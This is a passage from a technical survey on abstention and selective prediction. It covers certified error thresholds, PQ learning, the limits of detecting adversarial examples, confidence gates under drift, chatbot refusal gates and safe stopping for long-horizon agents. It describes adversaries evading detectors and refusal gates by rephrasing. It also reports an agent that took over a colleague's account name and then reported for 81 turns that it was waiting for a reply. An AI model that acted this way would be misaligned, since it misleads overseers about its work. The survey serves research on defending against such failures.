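When a developer can identify the groups in advance, it can set a separate threshold for each. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced these figures to 0%, 0% and 11%.

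The full method certifies all groups at once by dividing δ among them. If a question does not pass its own group's threshold, the method tries the threshold of a broader group. Compared with a single threshold, the full method lowered coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. Selective risk fell to about 2%, so the method gave up more coverage than the 10% limit required. Neither model exceeded the limit in any of 500 trials, but by the rule of three the failure rate could still be up to 0.6%. The trials also reshuffled a single pool of 1,172 questions, so they provide less evidence about new questions than 500 independent tests would.

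Certifying many small groups quickly becomes impractical. To prove a 0.1% risk for each of 57 subjects at once, a developer needs about 7,000 error-free answers per subject, or 400,000 in total. Combining small groups reduces this number, but the combined average can again hide a group with a high error rate.

### Signs of a failed certification

A certificate is unreliable if the developer used the certification data for anything else. The bound is invalid if the developer trained the confidence score on those cases, added a new threshold after seeing the results, or changed the system after a failed test and retested it on the same cases. Even with fresh data, repeated attempts raise the chance of a false certificate. A developer who tests ten unsafe versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, has about a 40% chance of certifying at least one, so δ should cover the whole series of attempts.

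The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 scans come from 300 patients, or the same question appears in several versions, the test set provides less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

Unreliable labels can distort the bound in either direction. Automatic graders often accept only listed answers, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that such graders can reject a valid answer missing from the list. Even a few such mistakes matter when the error limit is strict. If a grader marks one right answer in 1,000 as wrong, 3,000 correct answers will contain about three false errors, and a perfect system will fail a zero-error test 95% of the time. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, coverage fell from 85% to 57%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 9%.

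The conclusion that label noise makes the method more cautious depends on the noise being random. If a grader misses half of the wrong answers, the true risk is twice the measured one. This could easily happen when one language model grades another and both have learned the same misconception. Having people check a random sample of the answers the grader marked as right would show how often it accepts wrong ones.

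Finally, the test cases have to match those the system will face in use. Wiesbrock describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cats measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses mostly dogs measures 86%. For the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Changing the system's instructions can also invalidate a certificate. When Salem and colleagues asked a model to reason before answering but kept the old threshold, its selective risk rose from 7% to 20%, twice the limit. A new threshold brought the risk back to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

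## Unfamiliar inputs and inputs chosen by an adversary

A certificate based on test data covers only cases like the test cases. Once a system is in use, its inputs can change on their own, or someone can choose them to make it fail. A program trained on lung scans from before 2019 had no examples of COVID-19 in its training data, and spammers keep making new versions of explicit images to get them past filters.

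Declining nearly every case still keeps the released-error rate low after any such change, but a system with no ability at the task could do the same. It is harder to keep errors low on unfamiliar cases while still answering the familiar ones.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a gate can do this under certain assumptions. In their setting, called PQ learning, the training cases come from a distribution P and have correct labels. The test cases come from a distribution Q, which can be anything, and have no labels. From these the learner produces a classifier and a gate that, with high probability, must satisfy

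share of P cases rejected + released-error rate on Q ≤ ε

The formula limits rejections only for cases like the training cases. No learner is guaranteed to answer many test cases, because Q might consist entirely of inputs that it has no basis for labelling. But rejections grow no faster than the inputs change. If 10% of the test cases are of a new kind and the rest are ordinary, the gate rejects at most 10% + ε of the test cases, and if all are new, it may reject everything. When the gate rejects most of the test cases, selective risk can still be high, because the formula limits the released-error rate, not selective risk.

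The learner also needs the unlabelled test cases before it decides what to reject. Suppose an adversary finds one image that the classifier gets wrong and submits thousands of near-copies. Each copy looks ordinary, so a gate that checks images one at a time will let them all through. The learner can detect them only from the unusual number of similar images.

An example shows how the test cases help. Suppose the positive numbers are those in some unknown interval, and all the training numbers are negative. The interval must then lie in one of the gaps between training numbers, but the learner can't tell which. If the gate rejects all test numbers in any gap that contains more than *k* of them, and the classifier labels the rest negative, the classifier makes at most *k* mistakes.

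### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other kinds of rules:

1. Fit a classifier to the labelled training cases.
2. Among all rules that agree with the classifier on every training case, find the one that disagrees with it on the most test cases not yet rejected.
3. If this rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the test cases, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2.
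4. Otherwise stop, and use the classifier to answer whatever the gate has not rejected.

The true rule agrees with the classifier on every training case, so it is always a possible rival. If the classifier were still wrong on more than ε of the test cases, the true rule would disagree with it on those cases and the algorithm could not have stopped. Each round rejects more than ε of the test cases, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training case, so it rarely rejects new cases of the same kind.

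The price is a large amount of data. With *n* training cases and *n* test cases, Rejectron keeps the released-error rate on the test cases at or below ε and, with probability 1 − δ, rejects at most this share of ordinary cases:

(1/*n*) × [(2*d*/ε) log₂ 2*n* + log₂(1/δ)]

Here *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the possible rules are. For rules that draw a straight boundary using nine features, *d* is 10. With a million cases of each kind, the gate may reject up to about 2% of ordinary cases if errors are limited to 2%, but up to 42% if errors are limited to 0.1%. Guaranteeing a limit of 0.1% on both errors and rejections of ordinary cases would take about 600 million cases of each kind. A better algorithm could not avoid this growth in general, because for some kinds of rules the amount of data must grow with 1/ε².

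The guarantee also assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class and stays the same between training and use, and that the labels have no noise. If even the best rule in the class gets a share η of cases wrong, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections will both be below √(η/8). When η is 1%, that limit is 3.5%. The proof is of little help for neural networks because their VC dimension is usually at least as large as their number of parameters. A network with a million parameters would need about 190 billion labelled cases for the 2% guarantee.

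Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and tested them on two sets of images. Half of each set was ordinary letters. The other half was capitals in the first set and near-copies of letters that the classifier had misread in the second. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain and evaluates each image separately, did well on the first set, rejecting 46% of the images, mostly capitals, with an error rate of 0.8%. On the second set it rejected 24%, hardly more than the 21% it rejected when all the letters were ordinary. The simplified algorithm trained a second classifier to distinguish test images from training images and rejected those that were clearly test images. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on both sets and rejected few ordinary letters.

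### Cheaper and faster versions

Part of the disadvantage comes from limiting errors and rejections separately. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) instead uses a fixed penalty for abstaining, as in Chow's rule. Its algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses the abstentions that give the lowest total penalty in the worst case. If abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error and 10% of test cases are new, the expected penalty per case is at most 1% plus 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*. With *d* at 10 and a million cases of each kind, the second term is 0.04%, so the algorithm does almost as well as it would if the new cases were marked as new.

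Both methods repeatedly search for the rule that best fits a set of labels, which can take impractically long even for simple kinds of rules. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) found the first efficient PQ learners for several common kinds of rules by assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as the bell curve.

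*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) presents a faster method, which finds regions that contain suspiciously many test cases. (The name refers to Chow parameters, not to Chow's rejection rule.) The algorithm first fits a classifier. Then, separately for inputs that the classifier labels positive and negative, it searches for a polynomial whose average is much higher on the test cases than on the training cases. If there is one, the region where the polynomial exceeds some threshold must contain far more test cases than the training data would predict. The algorithm rejects all inputs in that region and searches again. Each round removes a much larger share of the test cases than of the training cases, so the gate rejects few ordinary inputs.

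The improvement is large for rules of the form "at least one of these *s* combinations of conditions holds". With *d* yes-or-no features, the exponent of *d* in the running time used to grow roughly with √*s* and now grows with the square of log *s*. The method also works when no rule fits the labels perfectly, but noise still weakens the guarantee considerably. If the best rule gets 1% of the training cases wrong and the gate may reject 10% of ordinary cases, the method cannot guarantee a limit on released errors below 20%.

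### Detecting small malicious changes

An adversary can cause errors with inputs that look familiar. Adversarial examples are ordinary inputs with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong label. Classifying them correctly has been very hard, so many researchers have tried to detect and reject them instead. But Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are almost equivalent.

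A system with a gate is robust at distance ε on an input if it labels the original input correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance ε. Tramèr uses such a system to build a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly altered input, the classifier returns the system's label if there is one. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches within distance ε/2 for another input that the system accepts and returns that input's label.

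This classifier is right whenever the adversary has moved the input by at most ε/2. The search always succeeds, because the original input is within range and the system accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered input, which is within ε/2 of the original, so the found input is within ε of the original. The system either rejects or correctly labels every input within that distance, and it accepted this one, so the label is correct.

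The reverse also holds. Given a classifier robust at distance ε/2, one can build a gate robust at distance ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. An option to reject can therefore double, at most, the size of the changes a system withstands.

Both constructions rely on searches that would take far too long for a neural network, so a fast detector could exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely to help much, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. That is a judgement about current methods, not part of the proof, but results for certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, support it. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was right on 39% of images when an adversary could change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255.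 A certified detector handled 37% safely when the adversary could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

Tramèr also reviewed 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The main reason was that most of the developers had not tested their detectors against adversaries who knew about them.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check an image classifier's labels. The training used attacks aimed at both networks. Their gate releases a label only if the second network gives it a high enough probability, and it rejects about 5% of unaltered images. When an adversary knew how the gate worked and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, between 51% and 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the gate, depending on the dataset. Older gates based on the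 classifier's confidence or internal features let through at least 97%. When the limit applied instead to the total change across the image, the new gate let through about 95% on two of the three datasets and 38% on the third.

Of the unaltered images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier gets 7% wrong and the gate rejects about 6%, while 57% of attacks pass the gate. Adding these failures together, as Tramèr does, shows that the system handles at least 30% of images safely at 8 levels. By 2022, some classifiers were right on about 79% of these images at 4 levels, which by Tramèr's argument implies a slow detector that handles 79% safely at 8 levels. The new gate therefore improves on other fast detectors, but its results aren't evidence that detection avoids the difficulty of robust classification.

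A gate that rejects enough inputs can be guaranteed to catch every attack up to a certain size. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the fact that a small change cannot move an input far past the boundary between two labels. After a successful small attack, the wrong label has only a small lead over the next most likely one, so a gate can catch the attack by rejecting every input with a small lead. The guarantee requires a known limit on how quickly the classifier's outputs can change. For ordinary networks, the method estimates this limit, and the guarantee then covers only some of the attacks.

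But many unaltered inputs also have small leads. With an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, one version of this gate rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. When Zhang and colleagues used a classifier trained to resist attacks, the rejection rate fell to 32.2%, and the gate still caught at least 99% of attacks of the same size. A strict gate was enough to stop nearly all the attacks, but the system could answer most unaltered images only after the classifier improved.

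All these results concern an adversary who changes the inputs. A later section covers the different problem of an adversary who can plant a hidden fault in the model itself.

### Why the two results are compatible

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a gate can cope with any test inputs, while Tramèr proves that a gate adds little robustness even to small changes. Both count it as a failure to reject an ordinary input, and neither counts it as a failure to reject an altered one. They differ in what the gate knows and in what the adversary can do after the gate is fixed:

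| | PQ learning | Tramèr's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the adversary can use | Any | Those within ε of an ordinary input |
| What the gate can use | A whole batch of test inputs | One input at a time |
| Order of events | The adversary submits the batch, then the learner sets the gate | The gate is fixed, then the adversary chooses an input |
| When a wrong label counts | If it occurs in the batch | If any allowed change could produce it |
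| Assumption about the true rule | It belongs to a known, learnable class | None |

The most important factor is whether the adversary chooses its inputs before or after the gate is built. Rejectron's gate has to be correct only on the batch it was given, and it may still fail on other altered inputs that the adversary could have submitted but did not. Tramèr's construction needs a gate that is correct on every altered input within range, because the search could find any of them, so the construction cannot turn Rejectron's gate into a robust classifier. The PQ guarantee also does not cover an adversary who sees the finished gate and then chooses a new input.

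Tramèr's result shows only that a good detector would imply a good, though slow, classifier, not that detection is impossible. PQ learning assumes that the true rule is learnable, which is the hard part for natural images.

This makes it important whether a system can wait before it answers. A website that checks a day's uploads together can adjust its gate after the adversary has acted. A car has to respond to each road sign as it appears, so its gate is fixed in advance and Tramèr's result applies. (The next section covers a version of Rejectron for decisions made in sequence.)

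### When a higher threshold helps

Many changes in deployment, such as a shift in people's tastes or a revision to a hospital's procedures, involve neither an adversary nor a new kind of input. An operator who notices more errors may raise the threshold, but as an earlier section explained, this can make selective risk worse if the system is most confident about some of its mistakes.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the confidence threshold never lowers the accuracy of the released outputs. For any two scores *a* < *b*, the outputs with scores from *a* up to *b* must be right no more often than those with scores of *b* or higher. Suppose the operator raises the threshold from *a* to *b*. The old accuracy was a weighted average of the accuracy of the outputs now withheld and the accuracy of those still released, so withholding the first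 group raises accuracy if that group was less accurate than the rest and lowers it if that group was more accurate.

Doku calls a range of scores that breaks this condition an inversion zone, and acknowledges that the theorem amounts to little more than requiring confidence to mean what it is supposed to mean. In practice, an operator can use it as a test by sorting recent labelled cases by score and checking whether any group did better than all the cases above it. In one of Doku's examples, a hand-made score was meant to predict how likely online shoppers were to buy something, but the low-score group bought more often (9.3%) than the middle group (6.9%). A score learned from the same data put the groups in the right order.

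The main experiment used 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted how many stars each viewer would give a film, and the confidence score was based on how many earlier ratings the model had for that viewer or film. The table shows the typical error in stars (the root mean square error) as the gate withheld more of the least confident predictions:

| Share withheld | New viewers | New films | Later ratings |
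|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 |

For new viewers and new films, the model's main problem is missing data. Withholding predictions steadily reduced the error for new viewers and slightly reduced it for new films. In the last column, the model learned from earlier ratings and predicted later ones, by which time some viewers' tastes may have changed. Here, withholding more predictions reduced the error at first, but then raised it above its starting point. A viewer with hundreds of old ratings gets a high confidence score even if those ratings no longer reflect what they like.

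Recalculating the threshold from recent ratings did not help. With 15% of predictions withheld, the average error was 1.032, compared with 1.028 for the old threshold. The problem was the order of the scores, which a new threshold cannot change. Doku got much better results by training five models and using their disagreement on each prediction as the score. When the predictions with the most disagreement were withheld first, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 as the share withheld rose to 25%, with only one tiny increase along the way.

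Doku concludes that gating works when data is missing but becomes unreliable when the world changes. The evidence for the second part is thin because it comes mainly from one set of ratings and the differences are small. Withholding predictions at random moved the error between 1.024 and 1.028, so the rise to 1.035 is probably real, but some of the smaller steps may be noise. The success of the five-model score also suggests that the gate failed because its score was poor, not because gating cannot work under drift.

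Drift can also weaken a model trained to predict another model's errors, which is one of the main ways to build a better score. Doku trained such a model to recognise the 5% of predictions with the largest errors. Its AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training ratings to 0.62 on later ones, where 14% of predictions had errors that large. A developer who expects drift has to keep collecting labelled cases to check that the scores still rank predictions correctly and to retrain the model that produces them.

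### Refusing harmful requests

A chatbot can always give fewer harmful answers by refusing more requests, just as it can give fewer wrong ones. The difficulty is again in keeping useful coverage. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Gate | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Refuses 99% of requests at random | 1 | 9,801 |
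| Refuses 99% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones | 1 | 495 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 9,900 |

The second and third gates prevent the same amount of harm. They differ only in that the third separates most harmful requests from legitimate ones, which lets it answer 95% of legitimate requests. More than four in five of its refusals are still mistakes, because legitimate requests are much more common than harmful ones.

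Total refusal is the only gate in the table whose result doesn't depend on who is asking. If harmful requests rose from 1% to 10% of the total, the third gate would answer 10 of them instead of 1. People can also rephrase a refused request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A refusal rate measured on a fixed list of test requests can therefore make a gate look much safer than it is against a persistent adversary.

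Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information to decide whether to answer it. A question about the symptoms of a particular poison could come from a worried parent or from a poisoner. If both type the same words, a gate that has only the text must treat them the same way, however capable the model behind it is. PQ learning does not help here, because it assumes that the input determines the correct label. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this assumption holds for some explicit images, whose legality under US law depends only on the image, though the rule would change if the law did. For the question about poison, the gate needs more information, such as evidence that the person works in a hospital. Or the model could answer in a way that helps the parent recognise an emergency without helping the poisoner, but that requires improving the answer rather than the gate.

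A company that reviews requests in batches can look for the kind of pattern that Rejectron uses. A thousand similar requests in one day may be suspicious even if each one looks harmless, and the company can then block further ones. But it cannot take back answers the chatbot has already given.

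## Long tasks, irreversible actions and stopping partway

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Each action is another chance to make a mistake, and some mistakes cannot be undone. Unlike a chatbot that declines a question, an agent that stops partway can also leave the user worse off than before, because the task is half done.

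### How errors accumulate

If each step an agent takes has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting 1,000 steps right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of at least one error is 63%. To hold that chance to 1%, the agent's error rate must be about one in 100,000 steps.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
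| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same model to calculate how long a task an agent can manage. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it completes ln *s*/ln *p* steps with a success rate of *s*. It has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%.

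In a 1,000-step task with a 0.1% error rate per step, a gate that catches 99% of errors and ends the task at the first one it catches cuts the chance of a released error from 63% to 0.6%. But the agent still completes only 37% of its tasks, because it stops in nearly all the others. The bound on the shortfall applies here too, with full accuracy measured over whole tasks.

False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. A gate that wrongly stops 0.1% of correct steps would interrupt 63% of flawless 1,000-step runs. For 90% of those runs to finish uninterrupted, the gate can wrongly stop only about one correct step in 9,500.

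By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in 100,000 steps takes 300,000 independent steps without an error, but steps within a task are not independent. Counting whole tasks is better, because 300 independent tasks without an error are enough to show at the same confidence that the 1% limit is met, however the errors within a task are related.

### When steps are not independent

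The chance of at least one error in a task is at most the sum of the error rates of its steps. A 1,000-step task with an error rate of one in 100,000 per step therefore has at most a 1% chance of containing an error. At 0.1% per step, the same task averages one error, but the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 0.1% (if one task in 1,000 goes wrong at every step) to 100% (if every task contains exactly one error).

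The calculation that assumes independent errors is too pessimistic when errors cluster in a few difficult tasks. Suppose the agent makes no errors in 90% of tasks and gets 1% of steps wrong in the rest. The average error rate per step is still 0.1%, but only about 10% of tasks contain an error. Abstention also works much better, because a gate that blocked the difficult tasks at the start could prevent every error and still let the agent complete the other 90%.

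*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption on 19 models that had to complete jobs by calling web services. The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20. If the subtasks had failed independently, they would have passed 41% of the chains. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the end of each chain and the earlier steps it depended on. Successful runs typically needed 14 calls for 20 subtasks, so agents could evidently skip some of the work. The 74% also excludes two groups of chains that every model mostly failed, and including them lowers it to 61%. The test shows that multiplying subtask success rates can greatly underestimate success on chains, but not how much of the gap comes from failures clustering.

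Independence can also fail in the other direction, because a step may be harder in a long task than in a short one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open-weight reasoning models the same task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A step error rate measured on short tasks can therefore underestimate the rate on long ones.

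It is less clear whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on one set of research-engineering tasks were explained well by a constant failure rate for each minute the task would take a human. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate falls. But Zhao proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that it falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure in each hour and the other half have a 50% chance. In the first hour, 30% of tasks fail. The remaining tasks are mostly easy, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour and 19% of those left fail in the third, even though each task's hourly chance of failure stays the same.

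If an agent's failure rate stayed constant throughout each task, requiring it to succeed in all four of four attempts would cut the task length it can manage half the time to a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which that length fell by a factor of only about 2.4. In Zhao's model, this implies that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. But the calculation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, and Zhao's own experiments contradict this for two models. Developers therefore have to test agents on tasks as long as the ones they will do in practice.

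### Early mistakes and irreversible steps

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. Some of the fall may therefore come from steps that were wrong only because an earlier step was wrong.

This makes errors harder for a gate to catch, because a step can look sensible given a false belief. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner, and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If a gate had checked any one of those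 turns alone, the agent would have appeared to be waiting for an answer.

Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A gate that checked beliefs against this evidence might have stopped many of the runs in time. The study includes only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the gate would have interrupted successful ones.

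The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. If only two steps in a task can do lasting harm, holding the total risk to 1% requires an error rate of 0.5% on each of them, rather than one in 100,000 on every step. A developer can therefore concentrate checks and requests for approval on the irreversible steps. The 0.5% has to include errors caused by mistakes in earlier steps, such as deleting the right file from the wrong computer.

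### Asking a mentor

An agent that is unsure about a step can ask someone else what to do and then continue. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analyse how well this can work when some mistakes are irreparable, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it throughout. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

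An agent that always asks for help has zero regret, however incapable it is. The question is whether an agent can gradually reduce the share of steps on which it asks towards zero without increasing the risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help at a rate that falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To illustrate their construction, suppose the possible inputs are divided into 25,000 regions, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and the mentor's answer in one region gives no information about the others. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 96% of the regions and makes about 480,000 wrong choices. If each wrong choice carries an average risk of one in 100,000, the chance of a catastrophe is about 99%.

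The result changes under two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy, meaning the rule that determines their action for each input, belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. (A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated, while a stricter condition covers inputs chosen by an adversary.) The other is that lessons transfer to similar situations:

| risk of the mentor's action for *x* − risk of their action for *x*′, when taken at *x* | ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

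If the mentor has shown what to do in one situation, doing the same in a nearby one can add only a little risk.

Under these assumptions, an agent can bring both its regret and its rate of asking arbitrarily close to zero, given enough time. The algorithm learns which policies best match the mentor's answers, and occasionally asks at random to keep learning. It also asks whenever the mentor has never shown the proposed action in a similar situation. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits the harm from each. For inputs with a single feature, ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would bring about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most one in 10,000. The total added risk is then about 1%, and the agent asks on about 10% of steps. Over a billion steps, the added risk falls to about 0.1% and the rate of asking to about 3%.

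An agent that relies on abstention alone can therefore match the mentor's safety only by asking every time. To ask less often without adding risk, the agent has to learn what the mentor would do, which is a gain in capability.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, they have a 0.005% chance of getting through a million steps safely. Even the most reckless agent would then have almost no regret relative to that mentor. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial when the mentor is unsafe, and suggest avoiding applications for which no sufficiently safe mentor exists.

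This model compares the agent's choices with what the mentor would have done in the same situations, which can hide the harm from an early mistake. A driver who has gone into a ditch may do as well as anyone could from there, even though a better driver would have avoided the ditch. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the total reward that the agent and the mentor each earn when they start from the same place and act independently. There are no resets, and some situations may be impossible to leave. Under similar assumptions, both the average loss per step relative to the mentor and the rate of asking still fall to zero.

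The bound on the rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. With ten features, it shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/22) over *T* steps, so reducing it to one in ten would take about 10²² steps, ignoring constants. Starting with recorded examples could help, because this agent begins with no knowledge. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

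### Stopping at the first disagreement

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning from single cases to sequences of actions. The agent learns from recordings of an expert in a training environment and a new one, but only the training recordings include the expert's actions. The others show just the situations the expert met. Dashcam footage from an unfamiliar city, for example, shows the road but not how the driver turned the wheel.

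Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches the expert's actions in all the training runs.
2. Choose one of these as the base policy.
3. Choose a small set of the others as validators, using the recordings from the new environment. Whichever candidate is really the expert's policy, at least one validator should usually disagree with the base policy by the time that candidate does.
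4. Follow the base policy, and stop at the first situation in which any validator would act differently.

If the expert's policy is among the candidates, the agent usually stops before it does anything the expert would not have done. For experts whose actions vary, a similar algorithm adds up small differences between the policies and stops when the total passes a limit.

The theorem limits how often the agent stops in the training environment and how much more loss it incurs than the expert in the new environment before it stops. With a million candidate policies, about 2.1 million recorded runs from each environment are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the agent stops in at most 10% of training runs and that its extra loss in the new environment is at most 10% of the highest possible loss of a run. The same number of runs is enough whether a run has ten steps or 10,000, if the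 highest possible loss does not grow with length, as when the only loss comes from a single catastrophe. If the single-case method were applied separately to each step, the data needed would grow with the square of the number of steps.

The theorem does not limit how often the agent stops in the new environment, so the agent may stop in nearly every run if the change is large. More importantly, the theorem covers only costs incurred before the agent stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry roads that meets a blizzard and safely pulls over. But a car that stopped in the fast lane would score just as well, because a crash after it stops does not count.

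Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes over when the agent stops and the whole run is scored. This analysis assumes that the expert can take over at any time without penalty. They tested a practical approximation of the algorithm in five simulated environments, using 30 training runs. The stopping rule halted 2% to 6% of runs in the training environments. In the changed environments, handing over to the expert closed 51% to 99.8% of the performance gap between the agent and the expert.

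Handing over to an expert failed under some changes to the environment. When a simulated walking robot received a single shove at the start, handing over closed none of the gap, because the later situations looked like those in training. In one version of the game Space Invaders, the agent handed over so late that the expert did worse than the agent would have done if it had never handed over.

### What a safe stop requires

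In many real tasks, the moment of stopping determines how much harm follows:

| Task | If the agent simply stops | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in traffic | The car blocks a lane, and another may hit it | Move to the roadside first |
| Moving a database to a new format | Old and new records are mixed, and programs that use them may fail | Finish or undo the current batch, and keep the old copy |
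| Adjusting a patient's blood-pressure drug | Blood pressure may become dangerous, whether the drug stops or the dose stays fixed | Switch to a backup plan set by a clinician, and call for help |

Chow's rule still applies, but the penalty for abstaining changes from step to step. The agent should stop now only if the expected harm from stopping is lower than the expected harm from continuing to the next safe stopping point. Suppose five batches remain before a database is consistent again, and each has a 0.2% chance of corrupting it, so continuing carries a risk of about 1%. If stopping immediately has a 20% chance of doing equal harm, the agent should continue. Declining the job before the first batch would have caused no such harm.

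An agent can stop safely only if it can get from its current state to one that stays safe until the fallback responds. A car on the roadside may be able to wait an hour, while a patient may have only minutes. Pulling over in a blizzard requires steering on ice, so the agent's doubt about driving on also applies to pulling over. A developer therefore has to test the stopping manoeuvre under the conditions that will trigger it, and set the gate to act while there is still time to complete it.

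Whoever takes over needs a record of the changes the agent has already made outside its own memory. If the agent that renamed its account had just stopped, the wrong name would have remained. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the original mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent can make matters worse, since it may repeat a payment that has already gone through. The fallback must also be able to handle the case, which a later section examines.

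### Agents that pause before acting

Stopping before an action often avoids these problems, because there is nothing to undo. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), explicitly allowing language-model agents to quit made them substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness. But quitting ends the whole task, even when asking one question would have resolved the doubt.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues for a more limited pause, called informed abstention. The agent holds back its next action, states what is missing and takes a specific step to resolve it. If someone asks it to "give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company has two Sarahs, it asks which one. If it has restarted a server but cannot tell whether the restart worked, it checks once more and hands over the task if that fails. If an action needs approval that nobody has given, it describes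 exactly what it plans to do and waits.

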